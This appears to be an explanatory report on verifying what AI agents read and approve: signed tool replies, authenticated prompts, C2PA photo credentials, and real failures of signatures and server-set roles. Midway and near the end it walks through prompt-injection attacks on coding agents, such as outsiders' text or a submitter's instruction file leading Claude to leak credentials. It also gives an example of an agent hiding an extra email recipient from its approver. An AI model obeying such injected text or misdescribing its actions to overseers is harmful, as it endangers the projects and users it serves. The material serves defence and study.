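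Even if you know who operates an agent, you may not know which model it is running. SPIFFE, an established industry standard, gives programs on a company's servers a signed identity. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this identifies the running container or machine, not the model inside it, so an operator could swap in a different model and keep the same identity. The paper proposes adding a hash of the model, a record of its behaviour and a signed delegation from a responsible person, but nobody has deployed this research design.

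Similarly, an agent may hold a valid access token for a service even though its user never asked for the particular action. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a prototype in which the agent declares, in a fixed format, what it is about to do. The server compares the declaration with its own records of the request, the policy and the tool. It blocks the action if they contradict each other, and a match never gives the agent extra permissions. The prototype let none of 96 deliberate contradictions through, though Zhu and Wang wrote these test cases themselves.

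### How a harness checks a signed reply

Most tool results have no signature of their own. If the harness connects over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, it can verify which domain it reached and that nobody changed the reply on the way. HTTPS no longer protects the reply once the harness stores it or passes it to another agent, which is when a signature becomes useful.

Suppose an agent asks an issue tracker, a site where people report bugs, for issue 412. A signed exchange could work as follows:

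1. The harness sends the request with a nonce, a random value that it will not use again.
2. The tracker puts together the reply, adds the issue number, the nonce and the time, and signs all of it with its private key.
3. The harness looks up the tracker's public key in its own trust list and ignores any key that comes with the reply.
4. The harness checks the signature against the reply it received.
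5. The harness confirms that the issue number and nonce match its request and that the time is recent. It then gives the model the text and, in a separate field, the result of the check.

The nonce guards against replay. If someone recorded a genuine reply showing issue 412 as open and resent it after the issue had closed, the harness would reject it because its nonce would be old. A timestamp alone is weaker, since a harness that accepts replies up to five minutes old would accept a four-minute-old copy.

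Messages that the agent didn't request, such as a notice of a new comment, have no nonce to compare. Instead, the tracker can give each notice a unique number and a timestamp. The harness then rejects old notices and stores the numbers of recent ones to detect repeats.

As with email authentication results, the harness should rely on its own signature check, not on a line in the reply that reports a valid signature.

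### Signing prompts and memory

After a reply reaches the agent, the model uses it to write further instructions, and the harness may keep it in memory for weeks. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, February 2026) proposes signing at these later stages too. The research proposal is built on a platform from MACAW Security, where Rajagopalan works.

In this design, an authenticated prompt is a signed instruction that records where it came from. If a user asks for an analysis of sales data, the agent might derive a second prompt to search a quarterly report. The software signs the new prompt's text along with its identifier, its parent prompt and its policy. It also attaches the user's original request so that a later check can compare the new prompt with it.

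A policy consists of allowed resources *A*, denied resources *D* and constraints such as read-only access. The software works out a new prompt's policy from those of the parent prompt, the tool and the organisation:

*A*(new) = *A*(parent) ∩ *A*(tool) ∩ *A*(organisation)

*D*(new) = *D*(parent) ∪ *D*(tool) ∪ *D*(organisation)

All three policies must allow access to a resource. Where their constraints differ, the strictest applies. If the user's request came with a ban on password files, no later prompt can lift it, whatever the model has read since.

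Rajagopalan and Rao prove four theorems about this scheme. Permissions never grow from one prompt to the next, and a denial passes to every later prompt. The chain of prompts has a maximum length, and no later prompt can reach a resource that the first one denied. The first two theorems follow directly from the set operations above, the third from a rule that rejects longer chains, and the fourth from applying the second to the first prompt.

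The theorems assume that attackers can't break the signatures or hashes, tamper with the registry of agents' keys, or alter the model's output at the provider. They apply only to tool calls that pass through the checking software. Most importantly, they take the policy as given, and Rajagopalan and Rao say their biggest limitation is the need to write good policies.

In this scheme, the policy protects against prompt injection better than the signature does. If a stranger's text leads the model to write a harmful prompt, the software signs that prompt with the agent's own key, so the signature is valid. The policy blocks the prompt if it requests a denied resource, but not if it makes harmful use of an allowed one.

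For memory, the proposal uses a hash chain. After each tool call, the software computes a new hash from the previous hash, the signature on the request and the result:

*H*(new) = SHA-256(*H*(previous), request signature, result)

The chain uses SHA-256, a standard hash method. Each hash depends on everything before it, so if somebody later inserts a line saying that the user is an administrator, the hashes no longer match. Every memory also belongs to one user or agent, and its sequence number goes up with each call, so the software can reject a request copied from an earlier point. But the chain protects whatever the tool returned, including any false statements.

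Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system detected every attack in six categories, including injected commands, altered memory and replay, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. They postpone the full details of the evaluation to later appendices, which makes the perfect detection rate hard to assess. To detect one category, requests that drift from the user's purpose through gradual rephrasing, the system scores how far the meaning has moved. The theorems don't cover that score.

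### Who is entitled to state which fact?

Suppose the tracker's reply about issue 412 passes every check and contains a comment from dana-k, a stranger to the project: "The login page crashes on my phone. The security team has approved removing the login check." The signature proves that the tracker sent this comment, but it is no evidence that what dana-k wrote is true.

| Part of the signed reply | Who decided what it contains? | What does the tracker's signature prove? |
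|---|---|---|
| Status of the issue | The tracker, after an action by a user with permission | That the tracker recorded this status |
| Account name and time of the comment | The tracker | Which account posted it, and when, according to the tracker |
| Report of a crash | dana-k | That the tracker sent these words, not that the page crashes |
| Claim of approval | dana-k | That the tracker sent these words, not that anyone approved anything |

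A harness that marked the whole reply "verified" would make dana-k's statements seem as credible as the tracker's own data. It should pass the fields on separately and label the ones that are attested by the tracker. Even then, the agent needs some way to decide which of dana-k's statements to accept.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, had agents choose between two software packages, where the publisher of one had falsely written in its package's description that the other was no longer maintained. The publisher used its own account and gave the agents no instructions, so there was no forged identity or injected command to detect. The agents chose the wrong package in all 72 test cases. With a valid signature attached, they still did so in 69, a difference too small to show that the signature helped. In half of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason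 to believe the claim.

Louck and colleagues use "standing" to mean a speaker's entitlement to make a claim about a particular subject. They admit a claim if the speaker is its subject, or if the platform has authorized the speaker to make that type of claim. A publisher may describe its own package but may not declare a rival's package abandoned. Software can apply this rule without checking whether the rival's package really is abandoned. But a model must work out from ordinary prose who each sentence is about, and it can make mistakes.

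Telling an agent who wrote a text and letting it judge the claims may not protect it from false ones. When Louck and colleagues rewrote each package description as a quotation from its publisher, the false claim still worked in all 72 cases. Adding a warning that nobody had checked statements about other packages reduced this to 51. Deleting the sentence containing the claim stopped all 72, but it also changed the agent's choice in 2.6% of 353 comparisons between real packages with no planted claim.

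Across 13 further models, the false claim succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, but the rate ranged from zero with GPT-5.5 to 87.5% with Mistral Nemo. About a tenth of those successes remained when the sentence was removed.

The rule's design leaves gaps. A publisher can falsely praise its own package, because it has standing to describe it. The rule would also remove a true warning that a rival's package has a security hole, unless the platform had authorized the people who issue such warnings. Individual verdicts are also unreliable. When two models screened the same 600 pairs of real entries, one flagged six pairs and the other flagged four, but they agreed on only two.

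An issue tracker needs a different list of entitlements from a package catalogue because outsiders are supposed to use it to make claims about other people's software. Applying the rule literally would throw out every bug report. A project could instead let anyone report a crash, which the agent can try to reproduce, but accept security approvals only from accounts on the security team. The agent would then ignore the approval in dana-k's comment and still investigate the crash.

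## What can an agent conclude from content credentials on a photo or file?

Content credentials are a signed record of a file's origin and edits. They can be embedded in the file, so an agent that receives a photo secondhand can check them without contacting the source. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes the open standard for them. The standard covers images, video, audio, documents and plain text.

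If a credential passes every check, the agent learns who signed the record and that nobody has since changed the protected parts of the file. The record could still be false if the signer was dishonest or the signer's equipment didn't work properly.

### How a camera makes a credential

C2PA calls the record a manifest. Under version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, a camera builds one roughly as follows:

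1. The camera writes assertions, which are separate statements about the photo. One might give the camera's model, and another might hold a thumbnail.
2. It computes a hash of the photo and stores it in a further assertion, the hard binding.
3. It lists all the assertions, with a hash of each, in a document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with its private key and attaches its certificate.
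5. If it can get online, it asks a time-stamping authority to countersign the signature along with the current time.
6. It puts the finished manifest into the image file.

One signature protects the whole chain. If somebody changes a pixel, the photo no longer matches the stored hash. If they also replace the stored hash, the assertion that contains it no longer matches the claim.

The camera can't hash the entire file, because the manifest that contains the hash will be part of the file. C2PA therefore lets the signer leave an "exclusion range" out of the hash, and this range may cover more than the manifest.

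When someone edits the photo, compatible software adds a new manifest and normally keeps the old one, so the file carries its history. A later signer may delete some earlier assertions, such as a location, but must record the deletion and is not allowed to delete the list of edits.

Other software can break a credential by accident. Saving the image at a different quality changes its hash even if the picture looks the same, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. A signer can also add a fingerprint or an invisible watermark, which can help software find the original manifest from an altered copy. C2PA doesn't allow either to replace the hash, because neither shows that the file is unchanged.

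### What does the signer vouch for?

The claim has two lists of assertions, "created" and "gathered". C2PA attributes the created assertions to the signer. The gathered ones came from somewhere else, such as a person typing a caption, and the signer only passes them on. The signature covers both lists, just as the tracker's signature covered dana-k's comment as well as the tracker's own data.

A photo's location could appear in any of four places, with different consequences:

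| Where the location appears | Can someone change it without breaking the credential? | Does the signer vouch for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Created assertion | No | Yes |
| Gathered assertion | No | No |
| Ordinary photo metadata that the hash covers | No | No |
| Ordinary photo metadata in the exclusion range | Yes | No |

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, a real example of the last row, put the location in the exclusion range. The researchers changed the location in one of the phone's photos, and a validator (a program that checks credentials) displayed the false location without flagging the change. C2PA allows such exclusions partly so that people can remove a location later for privacy.

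Developers decide which assertions go on which list. By default, the Content Authenticity Initiative's software for making credentials lists the hard binding as a created assertion and everything else as gathered, according to its guide *Writing assertions and actions*. A signer that keeps the default therefore vouches for little more than the hash. Older manifests have only one list, so an agent can't use this distinction to tell the signer's statements from somebody else's.

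### Valid, trusted and conforming

A validator grades a manifest as well-formed, valid or trusted. A well-formed manifest follows the format. A valid manifest also has a matching signature and a certificate that was in date, and the validator has found no sign that the issuer revoked the certificate. A trusted manifest is valid and has a certificate that traces back to the validator's trust list.

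An agent that wants to know who made a photo should require a manifest graded "trusted", because the signer's name may be self-asserted in one that is only "valid". C2PA (2025) specifies certificates in the X.509 format, which secure websites also use.

C2PA keeps one trust list for signers and another for time-stamping authorities. Validators must include both but may add further entries, so "trusted" can mean different things in different programs. Users can also add individual signers.

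C2PA runs a conformance program that certifies products and lists them publicly. Since version 2.3, the program has also set security levels for signing certificates, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA. A validator can use the level to distinguish a well-protected signing system from a weak one. The level describes only the signing system, so it doesn't show whether a particular photo is misleading.

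Golaszewski and colleagues are much less impressed by the certification. They say the program relies largely on what companies report about themselves, doesn't examine a product's source code or how it works, and has no security requirements for validators. If so, a place on the public list is closer to a company's own declaration than to an independent test.

### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photos, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Photographer Adam Horshack soon discovered that the camera would sign an image taken with another, uncertified camera. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the signing service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture.

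The certificate was real and the signature was valid. But anyone relying on them also had to assume that the camera signed only what its own sensor had captured, and the firmware didn't ensure that. Someone with a certified camera could therefore use Nikon's certificate to make images from elsewhere look authentic.

The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon then revoked all the certificates it had issued for the service and told users that the credentials on their photos no longer counted as proof of provenance. Honest photographers lost valid credentials too, because Nikon could not cancel only the false ones.

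Even this didn't stop validators from accepting Horshack's files, because the available tools could check for revocation but didn't do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his files correctly failed. He asked the developers of one tool to turn the check on by default, and he hoped a firmware update would remove the flaw in the camera.

The problem with validators lasted much longer than the suspension. In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues showed that Adobe's validator still reported the signature on an AI image from the camera as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither validator reported the revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, though PetaPixel had reported it in September.

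Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't support high-confidence results. They recommend secure enclaves, protected areas of a device's hardware that are harder to tamper with. An enclave could protect the signing process, but the camera's designers would still have to make sure only images from the sensor reach it.

### Revocation and timestamps

The Nikon camera case is one of several in Golaszewski and colleagues' study, which includes the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In this kind of analysis, researchers describe a protocol mathematically and work out what an attacker could do without breaking the cryptography.

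The researchers judged C2PA against five goals. Two come from C2PA, which says validators can detect tampering with the claim and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The researchers added three they consider essential: validators should detect changes anywhere in the file, agree with the signer about the timestamp, and agree with each other if they use the same specification and trust lists. They found that the specification and the products they tested achieve none of the five.

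The study's verdict on whether C2PA meets its own two goals depends heavily on revocation. Someone with a stolen key can sign anything, and a validator that doesn't check for revocation won't detect this. But if the signer's key is safe, an outsider who changes a hashed part of the photo still invalidates the credential. The study doesn't show that a stranger can forge any credential at will.

C2PA made the online revocation check optional to protect privacy, because a validator that asks the issuer whether a certificate has been revoked can reveal which file somebody is looking at. The signer can avoid this by attaching a recent status report, but a report from the day of signing can't show a revocation a month later.

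Golaszewski and colleagues argue that validators should have to check whether a certificate has been revoked, and that published lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better. The validator downloads the whole list and looks up the certificate itself, so the issuer doesn't learn which file prompted the search. C2PA doesn't let signing software use these lists because they can be large and slow to download. For an agent that makes payments or publishes news, missing a revocation is probably worse than a slow download, so its operator has good reason to turn on the online check.

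The camera's signature doesn't cover the timestamp, because the time-stamping authority creates the timestamp afterward by signing that signature. Someone can therefore replace a genuine timestamp with another, and validators will show the new date without a warning that it may not be the original.

An honest timestamp authority stamps only the current time, so replacing a timestamp can make a signature look newer but not older. The agent can still conclude that the signature existed by the stated time. It shouldn't conclude that the photo dates from then, because an old photo can mislead people when it appears to show today's news. A camera can also write its own signing time into the manifest, but that is only the signer's claim.

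A manifest without a trusted timestamp stops being valid when its certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a trial run by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. An agent should treat an expired credential as missing evidence, not as a sign of forgery.

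The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of the study's suggestions, but version 2.3 still leaves the online revocation check optional. The researchers say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Some AI image generators hide a watermark in the pixels, a pattern that people can't see but software can detect. The watermark can survive compression and cropping, which would change the file's hash. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that a manifest and a watermark can contradict each other about the same file even when each passes its own check.

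Researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an AI model, and added a watermark to each. They then signed every image with two different manifests. In one they disclosed that AI had made the image, and in the other they mentioned only an edit in photo software. All the manifests were cryptographically valid. Content Credentials Verify, a public checking website that didn't look at the watermark, described the same image as AI-generated with the first manifest and as human-edited with the second.

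The website warned that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. Their manifests were valid but not trusted, so an agent that required the trusted grade would have rejected them. A certificate from a recognised issuer would remove that protection. Ordinary editing could also produce the contradiction without intent to deceive, since C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose an AI origin and doesn't require editing software to look for a watermark.

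Nemecek and colleagues propose checking both labels and comparing the results. Their combined check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or degraded to mimic a screenshot before signing. They tested only one strong watermark, which they had inserted themselves. The test included no camera photos, so it doesn't show how often the method would wrongly flag one.

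When the manifest and the watermark contradict each other, an agent can't tell from the contradiction alone which is wrong. The manifest may omit the AI origin, but attackers have also copied some watermarks onto other images. If editing destroys a weak watermark, the contradiction disappears and only the misleading manifest remains.

Young and colleagues considered 60 possible combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, and found that 20 of them gave high confidence. In all 20, either the file contains a valid manifest or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. They suggest that public tools show only these results and leave weaker signals to investigators.

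In their procedure, a validator that finds a valid manifest doesn't need to check the watermark. This works when a company such as Microsoft generates and signs an image in its own secure cloud, because it knows how the image was made. But the procedure would miss the contradictions that Nemecek and colleagues created. An agent that receives files from many signers should also check for a watermark if it has access to a suitable detector, and report any conflict to a person. Companies may restrict access to these detectors because attackers could use them to test whether they have removed a watermark.

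Even an accurate credential can mislead. Young and colleagues describe attackers running a genuine photo through AI software so that its new credential makes a real event look synthetic. They recommend that tools show where the image was edited and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original. An agent that sees only "edited with AI" can't tell whether the edit retouched the sky or added a crowd that wasn't there.

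### How far should a credential change an agent's belief?

Suppose an insurer's agent receives a photo of a dented car and initially thinks it equally likely to be genuine or fake. Here, "genuine" means that a camera captured the scene and nobody has materially altered the image. Bayes' rule gives the effect of finding a valid, trusted credential that records a camera capture:

odds after = odds before × (share of genuine photos with such a credential ÷ share of fakes with one)

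Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of genuine photos and 0.1% of fakes have a content credential. Credentials are then 50 times as common among genuine photos. If an agent initially thinks a photo is equally likely to be genuine or fake, finding a credential raises the odds that it is genuine from 1:1 to 50:1, which is a rise in probability from 50% to about 98%.

If the credential is missing, the agent compares the share of photos without one in each group, 95% and 99.9%. Because these are nearly equal, its belief falls only from 50% to 48.7%. Few photos carry credentials today, so the agent can conclude almost nothing from a missing one.

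| Illustrative situation | Genuine photos with a credential | Fakes with a credential | Belief if the credential is present | Belief if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few cameras sign photos | 5% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 48.7% |
| Few cameras sign, and forgers have found a flaw | 5% | 2% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| Nearly all cameras sign photos | 90% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 9.1% |

The second row shows why revocation matters. Even if only one fake in 50 has a valid credential, the credential becomes much weaker evidence, because few genuine photos have one either. Once an issuer revokes the affected certificates, an agent that checks for revocation no longer treats those fakes' credentials as valid.

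The third row could already apply to a narrow group of photos, such as those from a newspaper whose photographers always sign their work. If a photo supposedly from that newspaper has no credential, the agent should be suspicious, provided it received the original file and not a copy from a website that removes metadata. A missing credential on a bystander's photo shouldn't raise the same suspicion. Young and colleagues warn that as credentials spread, people may start to doubt genuine recordings without them, including evidence of human rights abuses from people who lacked the tools to add them.

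The agent's conclusion also depends on how likely the photo was to be genuine before the credential was considered. If other evidence had left only a 1% chance, the credential in the first row would raise this to about 34%. Even a genuine photo may show a different car, or damage from before the insurance began.

### Reading credentials in an agent

These studies provide little direct evidence about agents that read credentials. Golaszewski and colleagues tested validators and Nemecek and colleagues tested a public website, so neither experiment shows how a language model would use the result. The closest evidence comes from Louck and colleagues' tests with software packages, in which models often cited a valid signature as a reason to believe a false claim. A model might make the same mistake with a photo if the harness tells it only that the credential is "valid".

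A model normally receives only the picture, not the manifest stored with it in the file, so the harness has to run a validator on the original file. If the harness resizes or converts the image first, the image will no longer match its hash, and the harness may report a genuine photo as altered.

The harness should give the model the manifest's grade, the signer's name and the created assertions, and keep the gathered assertions separate. It should describe the timestamp as the date by which the signature existed. C2PA's specification requires a validator that skips the online revocation check to report this with a status code. The harness can pass that on to the model as "revocation unknown" or run the check before the agent does anything it can't undo.

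Assertions can also contain text that a person wrote, such as a description of the image for blind readers. This text could contain a prompt injection, so the harness should treat it like any other content from a stranger, even when the signer is on the trust list.

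## Where have server-set roles and valid signatures failed?

A Nikon camera put valid signatures on pictures it had not taken. Similar failures have affected code repositories, software packages, email and the approval steps of AI agents, and the attackers rarely had to forge anything. In most cases, a server or signer had recorded something true, and other software treated that record as proof of something it didn't establish.

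Several cases involve GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. A project describes each job in a file called a workflow, and an event such as a new issue starts the job. Anthropic's Claude Code Action lets a workflow run Claude to review code, sort issues or write changes. In a September 2026 search, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that referenced Claude Code Action, compared with 2,200 for OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 for Google's.

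### Names that carried too much authority

A job that runs Claude Code Action can hold credentials that change the project's code, so by default only people with write access may start one. RyotaK (2026), a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security, reports in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the action checked ordinary users' permissions but admitted any account whose name ended in "[bot]" without a check.

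GitHub adds the ending "[bot]" to the logins of GitHub Apps, which are programs that act on the site under their own identity. Users can't put square brackets in a login, so the ending reliably showed that an account belonged to an App. But Anthropic's code also assumed that the repository's administrators had chosen to trust the App. This was wrong because anyone can register an App, and it can open an issue in any public repository, even if nobody has installed it there.

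An outsider could therefore put text in front of an agent that was supposed to take requests only from trusted people. RyotaK showed that such text could make Claude reveal the job's credentials, which were enough to take control of the repository. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the repository that holds Claude Code Action, so an attacker could have altered the Action and reached every project that used it. The researcher's demonstration ended in a harmless test commit.

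RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, Anthropic fixed it four days later, and RyotaK published the details on 1 June. One of the Action's two modes already looked up on GitHub what type of account had started the job and rejected anything but a human user. Anthropic's fix added the same check to the other mode. By default, this blocks every App, including those the administrators installed. A narrower fix would check each App's permissions in that repository.

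File names caused a similar problem. Programming agents read a project's standing instructions from files with fixed names, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and the harness treats these as instructions from the operator. But when an agent reviews a pull request, its working folder can contain the submitter's version of the project, including an instruction file the submitter has just added. The agent then follows the submitter's instructions as if they came from the operator.

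Isbarov and colleagues tested this and other attacks in real workflows on their own temporary repositories. At least one serious attack worked against each of the four providers' agents, and two of the instruction-file attacks also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face. Developers could easily miss such flaws in simulated tests. Of 14 attack routes that worked in real runs, one simulator missed 10 and two others missed all 14, because they didn't reproduce details such as the credentials that GitHub's software leaves on the machine. A harness could close the instruction-file route by loading these files only from a branch the project controls. Requiring a maintainer to approve every run is weaker protection, because the attack still works if the maintainer approves it.

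### Text that arrived after the maintainer's order

When a maintainer asks Claude to handle an issue, the job takes a little time to start before it fetches the issue's text from GitHub. RyotaK pointed out that somebody could edit the text during that delay. GitHub would still correctly list the maintainer as the person who opened the issue, and Claude would treat the altered text as the maintainer's.

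Outsiders can't normally edit other people's issues. But Anthropic had published an example workflow that let anyone start an agent with permission to edit them, and many projects had copied it. RyotaK showed that an outsider could take over this permission and use it to attack a second, more powerful workflow. On 17 February 2026, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline, which makes another programming agent.

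Anthropic responded by making the Action ignore issues and comments edited after the job was triggered. This protection depended on getting the trigger time right. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes how the security company CodeAnt AI found in August 2026 that the Action could get that time wrong.

Some projects start Claude by attaching a label to an issue. GitHub's triage role lets a collaborator write comments and manage labels but not change code. Claude Code Action correctly refused to start a job for a triage user. But when a maintainer started one, the Action set the start time to the last time anyone had attached a label with that name. A triage user could move this cutoff later by reattaching the label, and the Action would then treat a comment written after the maintainer's order as if it had been there beforehand. GitHub recorded both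 events accurately, but the Action checked the permission for the maintainer's event and took the time from the triage user's.

In CodeAnt's lab test, a maintainer's task told Claude to copy a value from the discussion into a file and push the result. Claude copied and pushed a value from a comment that the triage user had added too late. The comment contained only the value, with no instructions. Claude didn't copy and push the value when the later tag had a different name, or when the test required the same person to have attached both tags.

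The flaw affected only projects that used tags in this way and had triage users, and it could be exploited only if the comment arrived before the job fetched the discussion. CodeAnt used local repositories and invented credentials. Anthropic confirmed the flaw and rated its severity 7.5 out of 10, but CodeAnt knew of no confirmed fix by 24 August. Jha recommends that the Action carry one event's identifier from the permission check to the end of the job. Checking that the same person attached both tags would help but would not be enough, because one person can attach a tag twice.

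### Approving one action and running another

Many agents wait for a person's approval before they send money or delete files. European payment rules require the code a payer enters to be tied to the amount and the payee, so that changing either cancels the approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined whether the approval steps in ten agent runtimes, the software on which developers build agents, offer similar protection.

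Researchers were able to test whether eight approval mechanisms ran only what the person had approved. Three did: the OpenAI Agents SDK, the Model Context Protocol's Python software, and the step in AutoGen that approves code. Google's ADK rejected mismatched confirmations, but anyone who could write to its stored sessions could still change the action. LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI allowed a change after approval. LangGraph and Agno, for example, save the details of the proposed action while they wait, then run whatever the saved details have become when they receive "approve", so a payment that a person genuinely approved can go to somebody else.

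In five mechanisms, including the OpenAI one, restoring an earlier saved state also let the same approval run the action again, because the approval had no nonce or expiry time of its own. Kodathala and colleagues found that Agno's substitution flaw could still be exploited in version 3.1.3, the newest they tested, although an earlier report had listed it as affecting versions up to 3.0.9.

These were local tests, and most of the substitutions required access to a paused run or its stored history. Developers can close several of the gaps by letting only a trusted service resume runs. A different weakness remains if the agent writes the description that the approver reads. In one example, a user asked for a report to be sent to their boss, and the agent added a hidden second recipient. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the email based on the agent's description, which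 left out the extra recipient. All fifteen refused when separate software listed the actual recipients.

Kodathala and colleagues built a reference defence called ASU, which runs on a machine that the agent can't reach. It puts the requested action into a fixed format, shows the details on the user's phone, and has the phone sign a challenge:

challenge = SHA-256(version tag, hash of the action, approval ID, nonce, hash of any standing permission)

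ASU then runs its own stored copy of the action and marks the approval as used. If the agent sends back different details, their hash doesn't match and nothing runs. The standing permission applies when the user has chosen to allow similar actions in future, and the signature fixes its limits too.

ASU stopped every substitution and replay in the scripted tests, while an approval that named only the session stopped none. When shown the fixed details, the fifteen models caught 98% of attacks, up from 30%, but they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. Kodathala and colleagues blame most of those refusals on placeholder text in their test material. An agent that kept asking still won approval from a simulated person in 45% to 60% of trials. No real people took part, so the results don't show how carefully users would read the details. Using a separate phone was not measurably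 better than using a trusted confirmation window on the agent's own machine.

### Malicious packages with genuine build records

An attacker who compromises the signing account or process can obtain a valid signature on harmful content. This has happened repeatedly on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Many npm packages carry build provenance, a signed record of the repository and workflow that produced them. With npm's trusted publishing, a workflow authenticates with a short-lived token from GitHub, so the project doesn't need to store a long-lived publishing password.

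On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious releases across 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites. All of them had valid provenance records. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for these records, code from an outsider's pull request had run in one of TanStack's workflows and tampered with a cache of files that several workflows shared. The release workflow later loaded those files, and the attackers' code took the workflow's token and used it to publish. The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's build service, so a user who checked all three would still have accepted the malware. It later spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

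SLSA says that npm's provenance reaches only Build Level 2 of its standard, contrary to several reports that the packages met Level 3. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to stop one build from affecting another and to keep signing credentials away from the code it is building. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but Level 3 explicitly forbids the cache tampering used here. Level 3 would not have helped if a maintainer had merged malicious code, because the service would have built that code faithfully.

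Both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, a warning sign that was not in the provenance. An alert for packages from failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. An independent party could also have rebuilt the packages from the public source and noticed that the results differed.

An AI agent that installs packages and treats valid provenance as a sign of safety would have installed the TanStack malware, although the attack didn't rely on one. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance. In September, according to Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026), researchers at CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to one more malicious package with valid provenance.

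Stolen accounts have similar effects. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) describes how attackers used one compromised GitHub account to spread password-stealing malware across hundreds of packages. The software company Grafana Labs lost control of a bot account after the TanStack malware ran on its machines. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company replaced the credentials it believed the malware had exposed, but missed one. More than two days later, the attackers used that credential to make commits as grafana-delivery-bot, then copied the company's private code and demanded a ransom. GitHub had correctly attributed the commits to the bot's account, but the attackers were using it. Grafana Labs refused to pay, reversed the changes and moved its repositories to short-lived credentials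 with narrower permissions.

TanStack removed the workflow trigger that had run outsiders' code with the project's privileges, turned off its shared caches and stopped using SMS codes for logins, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. In June, GitHub restricted less trusted workflows' ability to alter shared caches. It also began freezing important npm accounts for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to react. An optional npm feature called staged publishing holds each new release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor.

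In July, GitHub added a rule aimed at attackers who use stolen credentials to upload malicious workflows. If GitHub judges a workflow run suspicious, it holds the run until a collaborator with write access approves it while logged in to the website. An attacker who has only a stolen access token can't give that approval. The rule covers only public repositories, and it doesn't stop malicious runs that GitHub fails to recognise as suspicious. The rule might not have stopped the TanStack attack, in which the malware ran inside the project's own release workflow.

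Signing keys built into hardware can also be stolen. Some processors sign a statement about the software they are running, so that a customer can check a remote machine before sending it private data or an AI model. In October 2025, academic researchers published a demonstration attack called TEE.fail. They used physical access to a server to recover such a key from a current Intel system, and with it they could produce valid statements for a machine that lacked the promised protection. For earlier attacks that needed only software, Intel issued updates and let customers reject machines that hadn't installed them, but it says its products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. A customer therefore still has to trust whoever can physically reach the machine.

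### A genuine Google email, sent again

In April 2025 the software developer Nick Johnson received an email from Google's no-reply address about a legal demand for the contents of his account. It was a phishing message, but it carried Google's valid DKIM signature. The attackers had registered an app with their own text in its name, and Google's system copied that name into a real security alert it sent them. They then forwarded the signed email to their targets unchanged.

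A DKIM signature doesn't cover the delivery address, so the resent email still had a valid signature, and it also passed DMARC. As with dana-k's comment in the issue tracker's signed reply, the signature proved who sent the text, but not who wrote it.

This was a real attack on people and involved no AI agent, but an agent that reads email would have received the same passing results from its mail server. The recipient line still contained the attackers' address, so a harness could have detected the mismatch, although mailing lists and blind copies cause the same one in legitimate mail. Google at first told Johnson that its system was working as intended, but later changed its position and introduced protections against this use of its alerts.

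Those protections don't stop people from resending other signed emails. A sender can give a DKIM signature an expiry date, which limits how long a copy stays useful. Engineers at the IETF, which develops internet standards, have drafted a successor called DKIM2, whose signatures also cover the delivery address.

### What the fixes have in common

| Case | Did it involve an AI agent? | Demonstration or real attack? | Main fix or proposed fix |
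|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts ending in "[bot]" | Yes | Demonstration | Ask GitHub for the account type and refuse Apps by default |
| Instruction files in pull requests | Yes | Demonstration | Load them only from a branch the project controls (proposed) |
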